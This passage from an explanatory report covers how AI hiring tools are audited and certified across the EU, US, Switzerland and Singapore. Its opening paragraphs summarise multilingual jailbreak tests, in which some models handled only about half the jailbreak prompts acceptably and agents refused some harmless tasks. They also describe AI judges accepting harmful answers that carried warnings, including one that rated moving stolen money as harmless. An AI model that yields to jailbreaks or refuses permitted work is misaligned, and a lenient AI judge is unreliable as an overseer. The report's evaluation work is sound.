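In the chat test, safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English, though every language's average stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English result. Some individual gaps were larger, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreak prompts acceptably. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in several other languages.

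The agents showed no consistent ranking of languages. English was slightly ahead overall, but only because of one of the two models. With 156 tasks, the margin of error for a single language is about 8 points, so small differences mean little. The pass rates also mix safety with competence, because an agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or by being unable to use the tools. In English, about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks failed in execution. The low pass rates therefore don't mean that the agents acted dangerously in most of the tasks they failed.

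The AI judges were less reliable in some languages than in others. In the chat test, the judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers, 15.0 per cent of the Telugu, 10.6 per cent of the Mandarin and 8.3 per cent of the French. The most common disagreement was over answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information, which the judge accepted. In the agent test, a judge classed moving money out of stolen accounts as harmless. The judges in that test were mostly too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the human reviewers, so an auditor can't correct every language by the same amount.

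*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) recommends that people check a sample of the judge's verdicts. For a scorecard that covers several languages, the sample should include all of them, because good agreement between people and the judge in English could hide the judge's errors in Japanese.

A test needs more than translation to fit another country. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers from the perspective of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because the poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. Both exercises mostly used a single run per language, and the chat models are now old. The gaps will differ in size for newer models, but a provider still can't use an English result as evidence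 about French CVs.

### Three rules for handling change

Under the EU AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Article 3(23) defines it as a change, made after the system goes on the market, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose. The definition contains no number, though Sharma and Molamohammadi go too far when they write that the Act leaves the threshold undefined. A provider therefore can't look up how far a gap between groups may move, and has to test the update to find out whether it affects compliance. A bank that makes its own substantial modification to the CV tool, for example by fine-tuning it, takes over the provider's duties under Article 25.

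In the United States, the maker of a medical device can seek authorisation for future changes by submitting a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration. The plan describes the changes, how the maker will test them, what results they must achieve and what risks they carry. Once the agency authorises the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without a new application. This suits AI well because the maker sets the pass mark before it knows the result. The rule covers only medical devices, but a hiring regulator could copy it.

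AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, requires retesting on a fixed schedule. Its certificate lasts 12 months, with technical tests at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from Fin, which sells customer-service agents. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists bias among the harmful outputs that outside testers check each quarter. The Cloud Security Alliance explains that the standards body BSI audits the organisation's controls and that the assessment begins by defining which agents it covers. Desai welcomes a new offering that pairs the certificate with a SOC 2 examination.

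Suppose that the provider of the CV tool replaces the underlying language model and releases version 4 in June. On last year's CVs, version 4 shortlists 440 men and 330 women, whereas version 3 shortlisted 400 men and 370 women. Both versions shortlist 770 people, so the bank sees shortlists of the usual length. But the gap between men and women has grown from 3 points to 11, above the agreed limit of 5. The table is based on four assumptions: the AI Act's high-risk rules already apply, hiring tools can have change plans, the tool counts as an agent because it invites candidates by itself, and its last AIUC-1 test was in May.

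| Version 3's scorecard | AI Act | Change plan | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 3 points | Lapses if the provider finds a substantial modification | Lapses before release; 11 points fails the plan's limit, so version 4 can't go out under it | Remains in use until the August test |
| Score differs in 15% of name pairs | As above | Lapses if the plan includes this test | Remains in use until August, if the testers repeat it |
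| Manager approved version 3 | A new assessment needs a new approval | Version 4 needs its own approval | Remains on file, but says nothing about version 4 |
| Recruiters can overrule the score | The provider can reuse the evidence if the screen is unchanged | Survives if the screen is unchanged | Survives if the screen is unchanged |

Whichever rule applies, only the last row is valid evidence for version 4. The rules differ in how soon someone has to notice that the other rows are not. Under the AI Act, the provider of a hiring tool decides for itself whether the modification is substantial, and no outside body checks that decision beforehand. If AIUC-1 requires retesting only on scheduled dates, about 330 people will apply in June and July before anyone retests the tool. The change plan gives the best protection here because it requires the test before release.

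A change plan fails, however, if the provider doesn't know that anything has changed. Many tools run on another company's model, and that company may update it without notice. Scheduled audits should catch such a change eventually, but audits held only when the provider reports a modification may never catch it. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend both, with an audit at least every quarter and another after each supplier's update. For the CV tool, most of this could be automated. The provider could rerun the 2,000 CVs every week and before each release, and call in the auditor when the gap changes by more than it usually does between reruns.

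## Whether certificates carry over between countries

Suppose the bank opens a branch in New York and wants to use the audited version of the CV tool there. Its audit file contains three things that might count abroad: the test evidence, which records what the auditor did and measured; the auditor's standing, which is official recognition that the auditor is competent and independent; and the certificate or declaration, which has a legal effect, such as permission to sell the tool. A foreign regulator could accept the evidence as sound and still give the certificate no legal effect.

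### How ordinary products cross borders

Certification bodies typically need accreditation from a national body such as the Standards Council of Canada, according to *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a working group report from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute. National accreditation bodies evaluate one another under international arrangements and agree to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent, so a Canadian laboratory doesn't have to prove its competence again to a British customer. But these arrangements don't oblige a regulator to allow a product the laboratory has tested into the country.

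Governments can commit to accepting each other's assessments by signing a mutual recognition agreement. The European Commission lists seven countries that have one with the EU: Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States. Usually, each side accepts assessments by designated bodies on the other side, provided those bodies apply the importing side's rules. For example, a designated Japanese body could certify a product against EU requirements in the sectors the agreement covers.

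The Swiss agreement goes further. It has been in force since 2002 and covers 20 product sectors, according to *MRA Switzerland*, a page from the Swiss economic ministry (SECO). In most of these sectors, the two sides treat their rules as equivalent, so a product assessed under either set can be sold in both markets. For exceptions such as hot-water boilers and prepackaged goods, Swiss exporters must follow EU rules, but a recognised Swiss body can still assess the products.

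| Arrangement | Test evidence | Auditor's standing | Legal effect abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| International accreditation | Other members treat it as reliable | Other members accept it | None by itself |
| Mutual recognition, different rules | Accepted | Recognised for the importing side's rules | Market access, if the product meets those rules |
| Mutual recognition, equivalent rules | Accepted | Recognised | One assessment opens both markets |

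Countries with matching rules may still not accept each other's certificates. When the EU's new medical device rules took effect in May 2021, Switzerland had adopted corresponding legislation, but the EU refused to update the two sides' mutual recognition agreement because talks on wider institutional questions had stalled. Swiss manufacturers have since needed an assessment body and a representative in the EU, according to the Swiss government's 2025 overview of AI regulation. Recognition also requires continued confidence in the other side's assessments, according to the preamble to the EU's agreement with the United States, *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement*.

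### No agreement yet for the AI Act

The AI Act allows some foreign auditors to act as notified bodies. Under the European Commission's *Article 39*, they must come from a country that has an agreement with the EU and meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or an equivalent standard. Under the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 127*, the Commission is to pursue such agreements.

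No agreement between countries to recognise each other's AI certificates appears to be in force. *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law* (Sekine, 2024) found that the EU was not promoting AI governance in its trade or digital economy agreements. The most concrete step since then came in December 2025, when the EU and Canada said they envisaged "exploratory talks" on recognising each other's assessments of AI-enabled products (Government of Canada, *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership*, 2025).

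The Swiss government counted 12 of the 20 sectors in the Swiss agreement as affected by the AI Act, including lifts, toys and medical devices. It also counted machinery, which the EU has since moved to separate rules. If a Swiss company made a lift with a high-risk AI safety component, a Swiss body could still assess the lift under the existing rules. For the AI requirements, the company would need an EU representative, the importer's address on the packaging, and a second assessment by a body in the EU.

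The Swiss overview gave August 2027 as the expected start of this double assessment, but the EU's postponement moves it to August 2028. Extending the agreement to AI depends on a wider package of EU–Swiss treaties entering into force, which the Swiss government expected in 2028 at the earliest. The two sides signed a package in March 2026, according to Net Zero Compare. Switzerland would also have to adapt its product rules. It still has no general AI law, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a web page by the Swiss communications office, OFCOM. The bill planned for consultation in spring 2027 implements a Council of Europe convention, not the AI Act.

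The missing agreement matters less to the provider of a hiring tool, which assesses its own system wherever it is based.

### One hiring tool under five sets of rules

The table compares what different rules require on bias in the CV tool. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), a summary by two lawyers, describes the laws of Illinois and Connecticut. The Singapore row covers AI Verify, a voluntary government testing framework. Singapore's Workplace Fairness Act, passed in January 2025, protects groups defined by characteristics such as age, nationality, sex, race and disability, but sets no bias test for software.

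| Rules | Protected groups | Metric | Pass mark | Who may audit | What a good result brings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Those protected by EU law, including by sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability and age | Provider chooses and justifies it | Provider chooses and justifies it | The provider assesses itself | Support for the declaration and CE marking |
| New York City | Sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations | Impact ratio | None | An independent auditor; no licence needed | Nothing extra; a published audit allows use for a year, whatever the result |
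| Illinois, since January 2026 | All classes protected by the state's Human Rights Act | None; the law bans discriminatory effects | None | No audit required | No automatic protection |
| Connecticut, from October 2027 | Those protected by state discrimination law | None | None | No audit required | Courts may consider the testing |
| Singapore's AI Verify | Chosen for each test | Chosen for each test | None | The company or a tester it hires | A report for customers; no legal effect |

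No row contains a fixed numerical pass mark, so "passed the bias audit" has no common meaning across these places. The legal value of testing also depends little on whether the law requires it. New York City requires an audit, but a good result does not protect the employer from discrimination claims. Connecticut does not require one, but a court or the state's human rights commission may consider anti-bias testing when judging such a claim.

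The laws also differ in which uses they cover. New York City's law does not apply if recruiters give the CV tool's score no more weight than other criteria. Connecticut's will apply if the score is a "substantial factor" in the decision, which it could be even when recruiters weigh it this way. The employer would then have to tell applicants the tool's name and purpose, which personal data it analyses and where the data come from.

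Illinois specifically bans using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected class. The 3-point gap between men and women would not show whether the tool does this. To find out, the auditor would need a list of the tool's inputs and a test of how location affects the score. Illinois employers must also notify employees when they use AI for covered decisions, but as of June 2026 the state had postponed its detailed rules.

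### What the bank could reuse

The raw data is the most reusable part of the bank's file. If the auditor kept each applicant's score and outcome, another auditor can calculate whichever metric a foreign law requires. A verdict based on one metric may not hold under another. Suppose a tool shortlists 5 per cent of men and 2 per cent of women. The 3-point gap is within the 5-point limit the bank's auditor used, but the impact ratio is 0.40, half the minimum under the four-fifths rule.

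| Part of the audit file | Use in New York | What the auditor must add |
|---|---|---|
| Version, settings and test code | Reusable if the branch runs the same version and settings | A check that they match |
| Outcomes for 1,000 men and 1,000 women | Reusable for the ratio by sex | Race and ethnicity, and their combinations with sex |
| Verdict on the 5-point limit | Not a substitute for the city's ratios | Impact ratios for each category |
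| 200 pairs of CVs with different names | The method is reusable | Names that signal the relevant groups locally |
| Record of the manager's release review | Still evidence about that release | Nothing for the city's audit, which does not cover it |
| Recruiters' power to overrule the score | Evidence about the old branch only | A review of the new branch's screen and practice |

Missing data on race would be the hardest problem. A European employer may never have asked applicants for it, and New York City does not let auditors infer it from names. Even an honest, repeatable European audit could therefore leave most of the city's required table empty. A New York audit may also fall short elsewhere, because the city's required categories leave out age and disability, which matter in both the EU and Illinois.

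The auditor's legal status would be less of an obstacle in New York City, which does not license auditors. A European firm could do the audit if it met the city's independence rules. But an experienced New York auditor could not act as a notified body for a biometric system in the EU without an official designation.

### What a crosswalk matches

In October 2023, Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, and the American standards agency, NIST, published a crosswalk between AI Verify and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations. A crosswalk is a table that links parts of one framework to related parts of another. Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* describes its purpose as showing how work under one framework can help meet the criteria of the other. IMDA announced that the two frameworks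 were "aligned".

A company can use the crosswalk to identify existing documents it can reuse. But the links are often broad. The first heading in the NIST framework, Govern 1, covers whether an organisation has transparent and effective policies for managing AI risk. NIST (2023) links it to 17 items in AI Verify, spread over nine areas that include fairness, security and human oversight.

For the CV tool, a written policy on bias testing could help satisfy Govern 1. The crosswalk links that heading to three fairness items, but the policy contains no shortlisting rates. The company would still need to measure the gap between men and women, and that measurement would not show that it has a policy. An auditor using a crosswalk should treat each link as a place to look for evidence, then check whether the evidence is sufficient for the new question.

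NIST and IMDA added a crosswalk for generative AI in May 2025 (NIST, 2025). Other organisations can submit crosswalks to NIST's website. According to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, staff check that each submission meets the listing requirements before posting it. For example, it must reflect the NIST framework's contents and must not advertise a product. Passing this check does not mean that evidence collected under one framework will satisfy an auditor under the other.

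### Matching headings in ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, and EN 18286, the European standard for AI Act quality management, share many headings. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the October 2025 draft of the European standard, includes an official table of correspondence between the two. The published standard may differ in detail, but some of the matches in the draft give little information about how similar the requirements are.

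| Part of the EN 18286 draft | Listed match in ISO/IEC 42001 | Difference in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 Scope | 4.3 Scope | EN 18286 covers a defined set of AI systems; ISO/IEC 42001 covers the organisation's AI management system |
| 4.4 Strategy for regulatory compliance | None | The provider needs a new plan for meeting the AI Act |
| 6 Planning | 6 Planning | The EN clause covers risks to the quality system itself; the ISO clause also covers risks from AI |
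| 8 Product realization | 8 Operation | The EN clause includes design, verification and validation of each system; the ISO clause includes carrying out risk and impact assessments |
| 9 Operation and control | None | Much is new, but the rules on correcting failures come from ISO/IEC 42001 |

The "Planning" row is the easiest to misread. Because the number and title match, a provider could file its assessment of the CV tool's risks there, but the European draft puts those risks under clause 8. The last row lists no match for clause 9, although according to a note in the draft, the clause's documentation rule for failures is identical to part of ISO/IEC 42001. A company that relied on the table alone would miss records it could reuse.

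*EN 18286*, a presentation by Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) from the standards body BSI, rates the overlap between ISO/IEC 42001 and the draft standard as high for leadership, planning, support, documentation and performance reviews, and as weakest for controls on individual products. BSI sells certification, but the draft's clauses support its assessment. A provider with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could probably reuse its staff training records, internal audits and management reviews. It would still need design requirements, test results, technical documentation and a monitoring plan for the CV tool itself.

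Even when two files contain a control with the same name, the provider may have had more freedom to choose its controls under one standard than under the other. ISO/IEC 42001 lets organisations select their controls, but a standard that supports the AI Act cannot, as adamleonsmith points out. An auditor who wants to reuse an ISO/IEC 42001 file therefore needs to know which controls the organisation selected and which systems they covered.

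Even if the same auditor examines many of the same records for both standards, only EN 18286 brings a presumption of conformity in the EU, and only while the Official Journal lists it. EN 18286 has no special legal effect under New York City's hiring law.

### One test for every country?

Companies that sell abroad have good reason to want a single test. ECIPE's *How Important are Mutual Recognition Agreements for Trade Facilitation?* cites a 2016 survey of more than 8,000 EU exporters, who reported over 2,300 problems with assessing products for foreign markets. More than 90 per cent of these problems came at least partly from the procedures, rather than solely from difficulty in meeting the technical rules. Swiss companies likewise told their government that they did not want a "Swiss finish", meaning national AI rules that differ from the EU's or go beyond them.

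The survey is good evidence that duplicated procedures burden exporters, but it predates the AI Act and covers exported goods in general. It also counts problems without showing what each one cost. Reliable figures for AI are scarce. When the Swiss communications office sent companies a questionnaire about the AI Act's effects, very few replied, probably because they had no experience with the rules yet.

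The case for local tests depends partly on who should decide what is acceptable. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's working group, which included people from audit and technology companies, supports internationally recognised documents and joint certification. But it argues that standards bodies shouldn't settle society's values, and that governments must first say what certification should achieve. Otherwise, a standard may impose its drafters' values or let each company choose its own. A worldwide certificate for "fair hiring" would have this problem because the laws compared above protect different groups.

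Language differences are a more measurable reason a certificate may not carry over. In the joint tests by national AI institutes, an AI judge disagreed with human reviewers more than twice as often on Japanese answers as on French ones. A regulator in Tokyo would therefore have reason to reject a French test result even if it fully trusted the French auditor. The EN 18286 draft also addresses local differences within Europe by suggesting that providers consult people their system might affect, taking account of variation across the region where they will use it.

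This evidence counts against reusing results more than against sharing auditors. One recognised auditor could remove most of the procedural burden by testing a product against several countries' criteria in a single visit, much as a Swiss body can assess boilers against EU rules. The auditor of the CV tool could run version 3 once on each country's applicants, calculate the figures each law requires and issue separate conclusions. That would save the bank a second set of interviews about how the provider builds and releases the tool, and New York would not have to accept a European pass mark.

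Regulators could test whether to trust an auditor accredited in another country. Before the EU and Canada agree to recognise each other's assessments, they could have one accredited body from each side separately assess the same AI products against the same criteria. If their verdicts often differed, the governments would know that accreditation alone had not made the assessments interchangeable.
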